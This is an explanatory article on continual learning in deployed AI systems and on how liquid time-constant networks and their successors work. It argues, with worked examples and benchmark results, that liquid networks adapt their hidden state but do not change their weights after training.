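# Liquid Neural Networks and Continual Learning After Deployment: How They Work and What They Change for Safety

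## What is fixed and what can change in a released model

Continual learning after deployment means that a machine-learning system keeps gaining knowledge or skill after its developer releases it. Most AI products in use in 2026 do this only in limited ways, because the numbers set during training stay fixed until the next version. Researchers are working on several designs that would relax this restriction. Popular accounts often include liquid neural networks, which are small networks for streams of data such as sensor readings. Their neurons respond at speeds that depend on the current input. Whether liquid networks belong among these designs depends on which part of a system changes when its behaviour changes. How useful a safety test before release is for a system that does keep learning depends on the same thing.

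### Weights, training and inference

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activity influences another's. The weights, also called parameters, define what the network computes. A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, can have many billions of weights.

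The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Developers run an example through the network and compute a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the desired one. Calculus then gives the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new w = w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

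Here η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. Training consists of a very large number of these steps, and it succeeds if the network also does well on examples outside the training data.

Inference means running the trained network on a new input. The network uses its weights to turn the input into an output, which does not require changing the weights. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and also keeps a hidden state, a set of values that it passes from each step to the next until someone resets it. The weights determine the rule for updating the hidden state. A recurrent network can therefore give different outputs for the same input at different times, even when its weights have not changed.

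### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, networks that process text through attention, a mechanism that lets each word draw on the words before it. Developers usually train the transformer, save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at one moment), test that checkpoint and then serve copies of it to users. A model is frozen if its weights do not change between its release and the next version. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, points out that if the weights are frozen and nothing carries over between interactions, every copy has the same probability distribution of outputs for a given input, for all users and at all times. A benchmark score or the result of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) then also applies to the copies that the public uses.

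Developers choose to freeze released models partly because training a network on new data tends to damage what it could do before. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, as the reason the current generation of LLMs is largely static. Freezing also helps security. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news publication Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights. It adds that if every piece of feedback updated the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its initial training.

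### How a frozen model adapts in conversation

A frozen LLM can still learn during a conversation. After seeing a few examples of an unfamiliar format, it will usually continue in that format. This is called in-context learning, and it uses the text in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the effect famous. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the score rose from 81.5 with the instruction alone to 84.0 with one example and 85.0 with as many as would fit, without any gradient steps.

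How fixed weights can produce something so much like learning is still an open research question. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a partial answer for the transformer's basic building block, an attention layer followed by an ordinary network. Write W for the first weight matrix of that ordinary network, a for the output of the attention layer without the context, and d for the amount by which the context shifts that output. Now add to W the matrix

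ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

and remove the context. Multiplying out, (W + ΔW) a = W a + W d = W (a + d), which is exactly what the original weights produce with the context in place. So a conversation has the same effect as a small edit to the weights. The edit exists only on paper, though. Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never carries it out, and since it depends on the word being processed, it is not one altered network that somebody could save. The file of weights is the same at the end of the conversation as at the start.

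### Three places for what a system learns later

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify post-release learning by whether the change is in the context, an external store or the parameters. One system can combine all three.

What a model picks up in context lasts only until a new session starts. It is mostly text, so anyone with the transcript can read the information the model had, though not how the model used it. Part of it may be lost sooner because the context window has a maximum length. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that very long contexts dilute attention, and that how well a model uses a passage varies with its position.

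An external store is a file or database outside the network that the system writes to and later retrieves from. The memory feature of Anthropic's Claude works this way. The publication *Transformer* compares this to how the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, relies on notes tattooed on his body. Entries persist across sessions until someone deletes them. If they are plain text, a user or an auditor can correct one line without changing the rest. Hou and colleagues rate external memory as easy to write and interpret. However, an entry has no effect unless the system retrieves it, and a readable note can still be a poor record. They warn that outside text-heavy fields, summarizing notes can silently reverse a hard-won improvement because the summary omits the reasons for it.

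A change to the weights persists across sessions until further training overwrites it or someone restores an earlier checkpoint, which also discards everything useful the model has learned since. Hou and colleagues find that weights take the most resources to write to and give the most stable recall. Weights are also the hardest to read, because no single number corresponds to a particular lesson, though this may be starting to change. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) relays a report by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can name the game a small network was trained for from its weights alone, and can repair a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights. The paper's own experiment gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image-recognition networks as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Opus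 recovered real structure, but several of its claims failed when the researchers checked them against the weights. This is impressive for a network of a few thousand numbers, but auditors are still a long way from being able to open a large model and see what last week's users taught it.

A developer can keep a separate store or set of weights for each user, but copies of the same released model then become increasingly different. If the developer instead updates a single model for everyone, one user's data can change the answers another user gets.

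Whether a model retains what it learns after release depends on how a method changes its text or weights, as well as on which of the two it changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods under the same protocol on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, as it learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology. A method that only rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) gained almost 40% on the financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. The only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting level updates the weights while keeping the model's outputs close to its previous ones. Other methods that update the weights did not achieve this.

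### A reset test

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by an internal state z, which includes past inputs and outputs, memories, weights and anything else that affects its answers. The system draws its output for an input x from a distribution that depends on both z and x. They define a frozen system as one in which z never changes.

A test can show whether a change in behaviour comes from the weights or from the context, hidden state or external store. An evaluator clears the last three and asks the same questions again. Only the weights can then hold anything learned since release, so if the behaviour still differs from the released model's, the weights have changed.

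The simplest example is a network with a single weight, y = wx, released with w = 1. After release it receives the input x = 1, for which the correct output is 2. It predicts 1, which is too low by 1.

A frozen model does nothing about this. It will answer 1 the next time as well.

A second model keeps w unchanged but stores the error, e = 1. From then on, it computes its output with a fixed rule, wx + 0.5 × e × x, where e = 0 if no error is stored. Given x = 1 again, it outputs 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

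The last model takes a gradient step. With the loss ½(wx − y)², the slope with respect to w is (wx − y)x = (1 − 2) × 1 = −1. A learning rate of 0.5 gives a new weight of 1 − 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. Its output for x = 1 is now 1.5, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125.

| Model | w after the example | Note | Answer to x = 1 before the reset | Answer to x = 1 after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
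| Carries a note | 1 | e = 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Takes a gradient step | 1.5 | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Before the reset, the model with the note and the model with the new weight both compute 1.5x, so nobody could tell them apart by asking questions, however many they asked. After the reset erases the note, only the model with the new weight still computes 1.5x.

The model with the note is less artificial than it looks. Dherin and colleagues construct a simplified transformer, with a stripped-down form of attention and specially chosen weights, whose response to examples in its context equals one gradient step on those examples. For the numbers above, their formula also gives 1.5x, with w still at 1. This proves that a transformer can work this way, but not that commercial models do. *CLaaS* (2026) uses a similar setup in practice, as a baseline for measuring the value of updating weights. A model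 defending against attacks receives a growing list of past attacks and feedback in its system prompt. When the prompt exceeds 20,000 tokens (fragments of words), the software drops the oldest entries one at a time, which gradually resets the model.

Applying the test to a real product takes more care. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts system prompts and retrieval databases as parts of the system around the model, and a developer can edit either quickly. The tester has to restore these, along with tools and software settings, to their release versions, or the effect of new instructions could be mistaken for a change in the weights. LLMs also choose their words partly at random, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the weights have changed, and the tester has to compare many answers to each question.

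The test is also one-sided, because different outputs reveal a change but matching outputs don't rule one out. For example, the updated and released predictors both output 0 at x = 0, where the change in w makes no difference. Someone with both sets of weights can compare the files directly, but users and most outside auditors don't have that access.

Some designs are hard to place on either side of the boundary. In-place TTT, one of the methods in the Qwen3-8B comparison, is a form of test-time training that changes some weights while processing an input and restores them before the next one. It therefore passes the reset test between inputs, and in that sense it resembles a hidden state more than lasting learning. MemoryLLM, which Hou and colleagues describe, keeps its main network fixed and updates an attached pool of internal memory values during use. They class the pool as parametric,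 but an operator could wipe it like a memory store. The result of a reset test on designs like these has no clear meaning unless the tester states what the reset cleared.

### Continual learning, online learning and retraining

Hou and colleagues describe classical continual learning as training on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to the data from earlier ones. At each stage, the aim is to fit the current task while keeping the total loss over all tasks so far low. Retaining performance on earlier tasks is therefore essential. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* contrasts this with transfer learning, which reuses old knowledge for a new task without trying to preserve performance on the old one.

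An online learner updates after each example or small batch, in order of arrival. It still counts as online if it forgets everything from the day before. The predictor that took a gradient step was learning online, but whether it was also learning continually would depend on how later steps affected its answer for x = 1.

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) defines retraining as updating an already trained model on newer or additional data. Developers may do it on a schedule or when performance drops. The mathematics can be identical to that of continual learning, and Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when retraining is incremental and constrains its updates to prevent forgetting. A retrained model also fails the reset test when compared with the previous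 release. In practice, periodic retraining differs from continual learning because it produces a distinct new version, which the developer can freeze and evaluate before anyone uses it. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions and one-off fine-tuning by users from continual learning because neither adapts continuously and autonomously to experience.

Outside these definitions, writers use "learning" and "continual learning" loosely. Transformer reserves learning in the strict sense for changes to the weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* says that continual learning typically requires such changes, while Pacchiardi and colleagues count a long chat as its mildest form. A claim that a system "keeps learning" after release is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies whether the context, a store or the weights changed.

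## How a liquid time-constant network works

Liquid neural networks are recurrent networks in which the input also affects how fast the hidden state changes. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original design, the liquid time-constant network (LTC), for time series such as sensor readings and traffic counts. A single equation determines how an LTC behaves.

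### From a leaky neuron to the LTC equation

A leaky neuron has a state x that drifts back to zero when nothing drives it:

dx/dt = −x/τ + S

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, S is the drive from other neurons and from outside the network, and τ is the time constant. With no drive, x falls to about 37% of its starting value after a time τ, so a neuron with a smaller τ responds faster.

Older continuous-time recurrent networks (CT-RNNs) keep τ fixed and let a neural network supply S. Hasani and colleagues took a different form for S from biological models of nerve cells in small animals:

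S = f × (A − x)

In these models the incoming connections pull the cell towards a level A with strength f, and the pull weakens as x approaches A. Substituting this into the leaky neuron and collecting the terms with x gives the LTC equation:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I, t, θ)] x + f(x, I, t, θ) A

- x is the hidden state, with one number for each neuron.
- I is the input at time t, for example a set of sensor readings.
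- f is a small neural network that computes the strength of the pull from the input and the states of connected neurons.
- θ stands for the weights of f.
- τ is the neuron's base time constant and A is the level that its connections pull it towards. Training sets both, so they count as weights too.

In the leaky neuron, the number multiplying −x is 1/τ. In the LTC equation it is 1/τ + f, so the effective time constant is

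τ_eff = 1/(1/τ + f) = τ/(1 + τf)

Setting dx/dt to zero gives the resting value, the level at which the state would settle if f stayed constant:

x_rest = τfA/(1 + τf)

A larger f therefore makes the neuron faster and moves its resting value closer to A. The word "liquid" refers to the changing time constant.

In a neuron with τ = 1 and A = 1, an input that produces f = 4 gives an effective time constant of 1/5 = 0.2 and a resting value of 4/5 = 0.8. An input that produces f = 0.5 gives a time constant of 1/1.5 = 0.667 and a resting value of 0.5/1.5 = 0.333. Starting from zero, the neuron reaches 0.506 after 0.2 units of time with the strong input, but only 0.086 with the weak one. When the input stops and f drops to zero, the time constant returns to 1 and the state fades slowly. The neuron can therefore react quickly to an event and still keep a trace of it, without any change to θ, τ or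 A.

### The fused solver

In a working network f changes along with x, and the equation has no simple exact solution, so a computer has to advance the state in small steps of length Δt. The most obvious method, explicit Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by Δt and adds the result to x. If the steps are too long for a fast neuron, the computed state can be badly wrong. With f = 4 and Δt = 0.5, the example neuron would jump from 0 to 2, then to −1, then to 3.5, although the true state rises smoothly towards 0.8.

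Shorter steps would fix this, but a network with both fast and slow neurons would then need steps short enough for its fastest one. Mathematicians call such systems stiff. Hasani and colleagues report that Runge-Kutta methods, the usual choice for differential equations, are unsuitable for LTCs because they need too many steps.

Their fused solver computes f from the old state but applies the leak and the pull to the new one:

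x_new = x + Δt × [−(1/τ + f) x_new + fA]

Solving for x_new gives

x_new = (x + Δt f A) / (1 + Δt (1/τ + f))

For the example neuron with f = 4 and Δt = 0.1, the first step from zero gives 0.4/1.5 = 0.267, and the second gives (0.267 + 0.4)/1.5 = 0.444. The exact values are 0.315 and 0.506, so the solver lags behind the true curve. But it stays stable when the steps are long, because x_new is a weighted average of the old state, zero and A, so it cannot lie outside their range. With Δt = 0.5, the solver gives 0.571 and then 0.735, and it never passes 0.8.

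### Training by backpropagation through time

Developers train an LTC with gradient descent, as they would other neural networks. They use backpropagation through time, which means running the network over a recorded sequence, adding up the errors from every time step, and working backwards through the steps to find how much each weight contributed to the total error.

Suppose the example neuron, which reached 0.444 after two steps of 0.1, should have reached 0.5. The level A affects the result through both steps. Its effect on the first step is 0.267, which the second step divides by 1.5 to give 0.178. Its direct effect on the second step adds another 0.267, for a total of 0.444. With the loss ½(x − 0.5)², the slope with respect to A is (0.444 − 0.5) × 0.444 = −0.025. A learning rate of 1 therefore raises A from 1 to 1.025, and the neuron now reaches 0.455.

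The shrinking factor also makes it hard for an LTC to learn long-term dependencies. If f stays at 4, the effect of an early state on the outcome shrinks by a factor of 1.5 at every step, leaving about two millionths of it after 32 steps. Even at f = 0, where the effect shrinks most slowly, only about 5% remains. The gradient therefore carries almost no information about distant events. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge this vanishing gradient and write that LTCs "would not be the obvious choice for learning long-term dependencies".

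Backpropagation through time also takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store every intermediate state. In the 2020 experiments, sequences of 32 inputs with six solver steps per input required storing 192 states for each neuron. The adjoint method saves memory by reconstructing the states backwards, but Hasani and colleagues rejected it because the reconstruction introduces numerical errors.

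After training, they tested the network with the weights that had done best on validation data. Running the solver changes x but not θ, τ or A, which matters for the popular claim that liquid networks keep learning after deployment.

### What the bounds guarantee

Hasani and colleagues prove bounds on the effective time constant and state of each neuron in an LTC. The time constant lies between τ/(1 + τW) and τ, where W is the largest value that f can approach. The state lies between 0 and A. If the neuron's connections have different levels A, the state lies between the lowest and highest of 0 and those levels.

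The state cannot leave its range, however large the input becomes, as the example neuron illustrates with f = 4. At x = 1, the equation gives dx/dt = −5 + 4 = −1, so the state moves back down. At x = 0, it gives dx/dt = 4, so the state moves up.

These proofs assume that f is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, multiplied by positive weights, so f can equal 4 only if the scaling weight W is above 4. *Liquid Gated Attention* (Jiang, Xu and Yang, 2026) restates the requirement as a function that is strictly positive, bounded, continuous and increasing. The proofs also require the state to start inside the range.

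The conditions are easy to break. The 2020 paper itself gives tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, as an example of f. If τ = 2 and f = −0.75, then 1/τ + f = −0.25. The leak becomes growth, and while f stays at that value, the state moves away from its resting value faster and faster. Anyone who relies on the bounds has to check which function the software uses.

The output can be wrong or unsafe even when the bounds hold. Suppose a car converts the example neuron's state x into a steering angle of 60x − 30 degrees. Since x stays between 0 and 1, the angle stays between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. This excludes more extreme angles but still allows a hard turn into oncoming traffic. The bounds also hold for an untrained network with random weights, so they aren't evidence that a network has learned its task.

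### The 2020 experiments

Hasani and colleagues also prove that a large enough LTC can approximate any smooth dynamical system over a finite time. Ordinary recurrent networks can too, so this doesn't show that LTCs are better. For a finer comparison, the team fed a circular signal into untrained networks and found that the hidden states of LTCs traced longer and more complex paths in most settings. A complex response isn't necessarily accurate, so the tests on real data are more informative.

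The main baseline was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network from 1997 with learned gates that control what it keeps. The other baselines were the CT-RNN, the neural ODE and the CT-GRU. In a neural ODE, an unrestricted neural network supplies the whole of dx/dt. The CT-GRU is a continuous-time version of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified LSTM. Every network had 32 hidden units, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

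| Task | Measure | LSTM | Best other baseline | LTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | Accuracy, % | 64.57 | 68.31 (CT-GRU) | **69.55** |
| Room occupancy | Accuracy, % | 93.18 | 94.54 (CT-RNN) | **94.63** |
| Activity from phone sensors | Accuracy, % | 95.85 | **97.26** (neural ODE) | 95.67 |
| Handwritten digits, row by row | Accuracy, % | **98.41** | 98.27 (CT-GRU) | 97.57 |
| Motorway traffic | Squared error, lower is better | 0.169 | 0.224 (CT-RNN) | **0.099** |
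| Household power use | Squared error, lower is better | 0.628 | **0.586** (CT-GRU) | 0.642 |
| High-ozone days | F1 score, higher is better | 0.284 | 0.260 (CT-GRU) | **0.302** |

The LTC came first on four of the seven tasks and lost to the LSTM on the other three. Its clearest win was on traffic, where its squared error was about 41% lower than the LSTM's. Its lead over the CT-RNN on room occupancy was smaller than the variation between runs. The LTC beat the CT-RNN on six tasks, which suggests the variable time constant helps, though the two networks also used different solvers.

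The LTC also did better in further tests. Its error in predicting the motion of a simulated running robot was 2.308, compared with 2.500 for the LSTM. In classifying whether people were lying, sitting or walking, its accuracy was 85.48%, compared with the LSTM's 83.59%. Its lead over the best baseline was larger in another version of that test, 88.2% to 84.6%, but Hasani and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier paper and gave their own network the data in a different format.

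These results showed that the LTC was a competitive small recurrent network by the standards of 2020. The baselines did not include a transformer, and the stated aim was to compare types of recurrent network rather than to build the best predictor for each task.

One possible reason for the narrow margins is that an LSTM can already vary its own time constant. At each step it multiplies its memory by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input and hidden state. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, show that this is equivalent to a leaky neuron with an effective time constant of Δt/(1 − gate). A gate of 0.9 gives a time constant of ten steps, and a gate of 0.5 gives two. LSTMs therefore adapted the speed of their memory to the input before the LTC did, though the LTC, unlike the LSTM, also builds elapsed time into its equation.

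### Neural circuit policies

Also in 2020, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues arranged liquid neurons in a sparse pattern inspired by the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They called the result a neural circuit policy (NCP). Signals pass through four layers of neurons (sensory, intermediate, command and motor), and most possible connections are absent. The best-known NCP kept a car in its lane. It had 19 neurons and 253 connections, according to *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (Zong, Bierly and colleagues, 2025), a review with some experiments of its own.

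That count covers only the part that controls the steering. A separate convolutional network, the standard type for images, first reduces each camera frame to a short list of features, using its own trained weights to extract useful information about the road. The experiment therefore showed that 19 neurons can steer a car when they receive suitable features, which is a much weaker result than driving from raw video with 19 neurons. The small size also helps an auditor less than it would if the 19 neurons were the whole system, because a person can follow their activity but can't as easily trace how the convolutional network produced the features.

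A model with few liquid neurons can still be large. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (Thu, Oo and Supnithi, 2026) describes a digit-recognition model with 128 liquid neurons placed after convolutional layers. The complete model had about 2.7 million weights.

In Razzaq and colleagues' view, sparse wiring reduces a network's capacity but lets it use data more efficiently. They read the literature as showing that NCPs cope well when conditions differ from those in training, based partly on drone experiments, but do not improve accuracy on large benchmarks with plenty of data.

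### The closed-form continuous-time network

An LTC is slow because the solver takes several steps for each input. In 2022 Hasani and colleagues published the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), which replaces these steps with a formula that gives the state after any length of time.

Jiang and colleagues set out the derivation for a single neuron with no connection to itself. It relies on a change to the LTC equation. The last term, fA, becomes (1/τ + f)A, so that the same factor multiplies both x and A:

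dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)(x − A)

This equation has an exact solution, in which F is the total of f over the interval from 0 to t:

x(t) = A + (x(0) − A) e^(−t/τ − F)

In the modified equation, the resting value is always A, and the input controls only how fast the neuron approaches it. The example neuron would settle at 1 for both f = 4 and f = 0.5, instead of at 0.8 and 0.333.

The CfC that developers use restores the lost flexibility by learning more of the formula from data. Zong and colleagues give it as

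x(t) = σ(−f t) × g + [1 − σ(−f t)] × h

where σ is the sigmoid and f, g and h are small neural networks that take the state and the input. The formula blends two learned values, g and h, and elapsed time sets the mix. If f = 4, the weight on g is 0.5 at t = 0 and 0.12 at t = 0.5, and it then fades towards zero, leaving h. Because t appears directly in the formula, the network can handle readings that arrive at irregular intervals.

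A CfC is a trained network modelled on an approximate solution of the LTC equation, so it won't reproduce a given LTC exactly. According to Razzaq and colleagues, the approximation treats the input as constant between readings, and its error grows as the dynamics become more nonlinear. They also mention later work by Cantini and colleagues that computes an exact closed form to any desired precision.

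It is unclear how much speed this gains. Zong and colleagues cite speedups of one to five orders of magnitude over models that need a solver. For training on a set of intensive-care records, their text gives the CfC's speed as 160 times that of an ODE-RNN, a recurrent network with a differential equation between observations, but their table gives 16 times. Both comparisons are with other slow types of model. In their own training runs on intensive-care data, a CfC processed 384 examples per second and an ordinary GRU processed 1,298.

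### Liquid-S4 and longer sequences

The CfC still has to process a sequence in order, because each state depends on the one before. State-space models avoid this bottleneck by using a linear equation for the state, x′ = Ax + Bu, where x′ is dx/dt, u is the input, and A and B are now matrices. Linearity lets a computer work on many parts of a long sequence at once. S4 is a well-known model of this type, and Liquid-S4, which Hasani and colleagues presented in 2023, adds a term in which the input multiplies the state:

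x′ = (A + Bu)x + Bu

The input can still change how fast the state decays, as in an LTC, but the state no longer affects that speed, and the nonlinear function f is gone. The LTC's bounds are also not guaranteed, because this equation alone does not prevent A + Bu from turning decay into growth.

Zong and colleagues list an average of 87.32% for Liquid-S4 on the Long-Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences, and 96.78% on recognizing spoken commands, with 30% fewer weights than S4. These figures come from Liquid-S4's developers and were strong at the time. Input-dependent dynamics have since spread well beyond liquid networks. Razzaq and colleagues describe how Mamba, a widely used state-space model, computes its step size and its input and output weights from the current input. They also mention a family of "liquid-inspired" models with up to 8.3 billion weights, but a model with that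 label may not use the LTC equation.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests support the claim that liquid networks are small. In the intensive-care experiment by Zong and colleagues, models predicted a patient's next measurements from earlier ones. The CfC had about 11,000 weights and the GRU about 203,000, yet their errors one step ahead were practically the same. When each model fed its own predictions back in for five steps, the CfC's error was 10 to 11% lower. On a simulated walking robot, an LTC had roughly half as many weights as an LSTM, but its final loss was slightly higher and each pass through the data took seven to eight seconds, compared with one to two for the LSTM.

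Accuracy results are mixed. Thu and colleagues compared CfCs with LSTMs on four tasks but trained each model only once, so small differences mean little. On digits recorded by an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole frames, the CfC scored 99.38% and the LSTM 99.13%. On sketch recognition, the CfC scored 95.77% and the LSTM 97.01%. On handwriting, the CfC got 12.4% of characters wrong and the LSTM 10.9%, although the paper's appendix says the CfC's error was lower. The LSTM in the handwriting test was almost twice as large as the CfC and could read each line in both directions.

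On the remaining task, predicting sepsis in hospital patients, which model does better depends on the measure. The larger of two CfCs raised two false alarms, compared with 151 for the LSTM, and 94% of the CfC's alarms were correct. Thu and colleagues conclude that it suits clinical use, because staff who hear too many false alarms stop responding to them. But it detected only 10% of the sepsis cases, while the LSTM detected 22%. An LSTM with a stricter threshold would also raise fewer false alarms, and the paper does not compare the two models at equal detection rates.

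A liquid network's robustness to poor data seems to depend on the task and the kind of damage, though many descriptions call these networks unusually robust. The continuous-time equation alone does not guarantee robustness. Thu and colleagues deleted parts of the input after training. With 30% of the event-camera frames missing, the CfC kept 91.8% accuracy while the LSTM dropped to 77.5%. With 30% of the points missing from sketches, the LSTM was more accurate (74.3% against 68.8%), and the CfC moved ahead only when half or more of the points were gone. Zong and colleagues added random noise to the intensive-care data. At the highest noise level, the CfC's error rose by about 40% and the GRU's by about 31%.

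Long sequences remain the clearest weakness. Jiang and colleagues compared the CfC with other models, including a new one of their own, at estimating patients' heart rates from signals of 4,000 time steps. The CfC's average error was 9.77 beats per minute, about the same as the GRU's 9.64, while Mamba's was 1.97 and the new model's was 1.03. The CfC was also much less accurate than Mamba at estimating breathing rate and blood oxygen.

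## Whether liquid networks learn after training

The claim that liquid networks keep learning after training began with publicity for the original LTC. In 2021, MIT News described a network that "learns on the job, not just during its training phase" (*“Liquid” machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions*). AI Business repeated the claim that year and added that the network learns continuously (*Researchers propose ‘liquid’ neural networks that learn on the job*). In 2023, MIT EECS made the softer claim that liquid networks continuously adapt to new inputs (*Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*). If these networks did learn on the job, the weights in use would differ from those the developer tested before release.

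### Two meanings of "parameter"

MIT News explained the claim by saying that Ramin Hasani, the lead author, had allowed the parameters of his equations to change over time. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The parameters of a liquid network's equation change with the input.
2. A network whose parameters change is learning.
3. So a liquid network keeps learning after training.

The word "parameters" can mean the coefficients in the equation for the state x, such as the number 1/τ + f that multiplies −x. It can also mean the weights, which in an LTC are θ, τ and A. The coefficients change whenever the input does, as the trained equation prescribes. Learning usually means changing the weights to reduce errors, and an LTC's weights stay the same in use. The argument seems to work only because "parameters" changes meaning between the first line and the second.

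If the example neuron from the previous section receives a strong input, then a weak one, then the strong one again, its time constant goes from 0.2 to 0.667 and back to 0.2. The neuron has not become better at handling strong inputs. In a full network, f also depends on the state, so the time constant might not return to exactly 0.2, but clearing the state would remove the difference.

Hasani and colleagues give separate algorithms for running an LTC and for training one. The first takes the weights, the input and the current state, and returns only the next state. Only the training algorithm, which also needs the correct output for every time step, changes θ. Without training, the example neuron that reached 0.444 instead of 0.5 would reach 0.444 every time it started from zero and received the same input.

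A developer could keep running the training algorithm after release. In forecasting, for example, the developer could compute the loss once the actual value is known. The LTC would then be learning online, but an LSTM or a transformer could do the same, and the ability would come from the training algorithm, not the liquid neurons.

### Other networks that adapt with fixed weights

MIT News contrasted liquid networks with most neural networks, whose behaviour it described as fixed after training. That description fits networks that process each input separately, but several common designs also adapt to earlier inputs.

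| Network | What it recomputes from the input | What stays fixed in use |
|---|---|---|
| LTC | Each neuron's effective time constant and resting value | θ, τ and A |
| LSTM | Gates that control what its memory keeps | The weights that compute the gates |
| Mamba | Its step size and its input and output weights | The weights that compute these quantities |
| Frozen transformer | How much each word draws on earlier words | All trained weights |

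The LSTM's forget gate already acts as an adjustable time constant. Razzaq and colleagues write that researchers developed this mechanism independently for the LSTM and the LTC and recognized the connection only later.

The argument would fit Mamba even better, since engineers call some of the quantities it recomputes weights. Specialists also use "parameters" in the broader sense. In their comparison of continuous-time models, Razzaq and colleagues list time constants and gates under "parameter adaptivity". The term is clear to readers who know that a fixed set of trained weights computes these values, but a journalist or policymaker could easily take it to mean that training continues.

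The strongest case for learning without weight changes comes from frozen transformers. GPT-3 answered more questions correctly when its prompt included worked examples. The accuracy figures for LTCs in the 2020 paper measure how well a trained network handles sequences, but not whether it gets better at them with use.

### The case for calling it learning

Daniela Rus, one of the LTC's creators, made a narrower claim in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning*. She said that liquid networks change their equations in response to the input, specifically how quickly their neurons respond. This is accurate, and such adjustments can be useful. For example, a car's steering network can react quickly on a winding road and smooth out noise on a straight one without new training.

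Some definitions count this as learning. A running LTC isn't frozen by the standard of Pacchiardi and colleagues, because its hidden state changes. Psychologists and biologists often define learning by its effect on later behaviour, wherever the change is stored.

A recurrent network could use its state to learn in a stronger sense. In the reset test, the model with a note stored its last error and used it to correct later answers. An LTC's state might come to work the same way if someone trained the network on many different tasks, included the correct answers in its input, and rewarded it for improving during each task. Varying time constants alone don't give an LTC this ability, and the same training could be tried on an LSTM.

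The broad definition of learning is defensible if people apply it consistently, but it then covers every recurrent network, and even a thermometer that averages its last ten readings, so it doesn't distinguish liquid networks. It also doesn't support the contrast with networks that learn "just during" training, which depends on the narrower meaning.

The comparison with the worm may add to the confusion. Quanta Magazine mentions that *C. elegans* can learn from experience, but the LTC equation, which is modelled on nerve cells, contains no rule for changing the connections between them.

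### Drones in new surroundings

The best evidence that liquid networks cope with change comes from Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. They trained networks to fly a drone towards an object using only its camera, then tested them in places that looked very different from the training site.

A human pilot first flew the drone towards targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter. The team trained each network offline to reproduce the pilot's commands from the recorded images. They also varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, and made artificial approach sequences by cropping smaller and smaller areas around the target. As in the driving experiment, a convolutional network processed each image and passed 128 features to the recurrent network, which set the drone's velocity.

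In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. A flight succeeded if the drone got within 2 metres and kept the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. It failed if the drone lost sight of the chair for good or took more than 30 seconds to reach it. Each network made 40 flights at each of four sites. The patio was the hardest site because it had other chairs, some of them red.

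| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | **95%** | **90%** | **67.5%** |
| NCP with LTC neurons (liquid) | **100%** | **95%** | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

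The GRU-ODE combines a GRU with a neural ODE, and a temporal convolutional network looks at a fixed stretch of recent inputs.

On the patio, the CfC succeeded in 27 of 40 flights and the LSTM in 11, a gap far too large to be explained by luck in individual flights. From 20 metres, twice the usual distance, the CfC succeeded in nine of ten flights and the LSTM in none. In a course with three targets and several distracting objects, the CfC finished 14 of 20 runs, more than twice as many as any non-liquid network.

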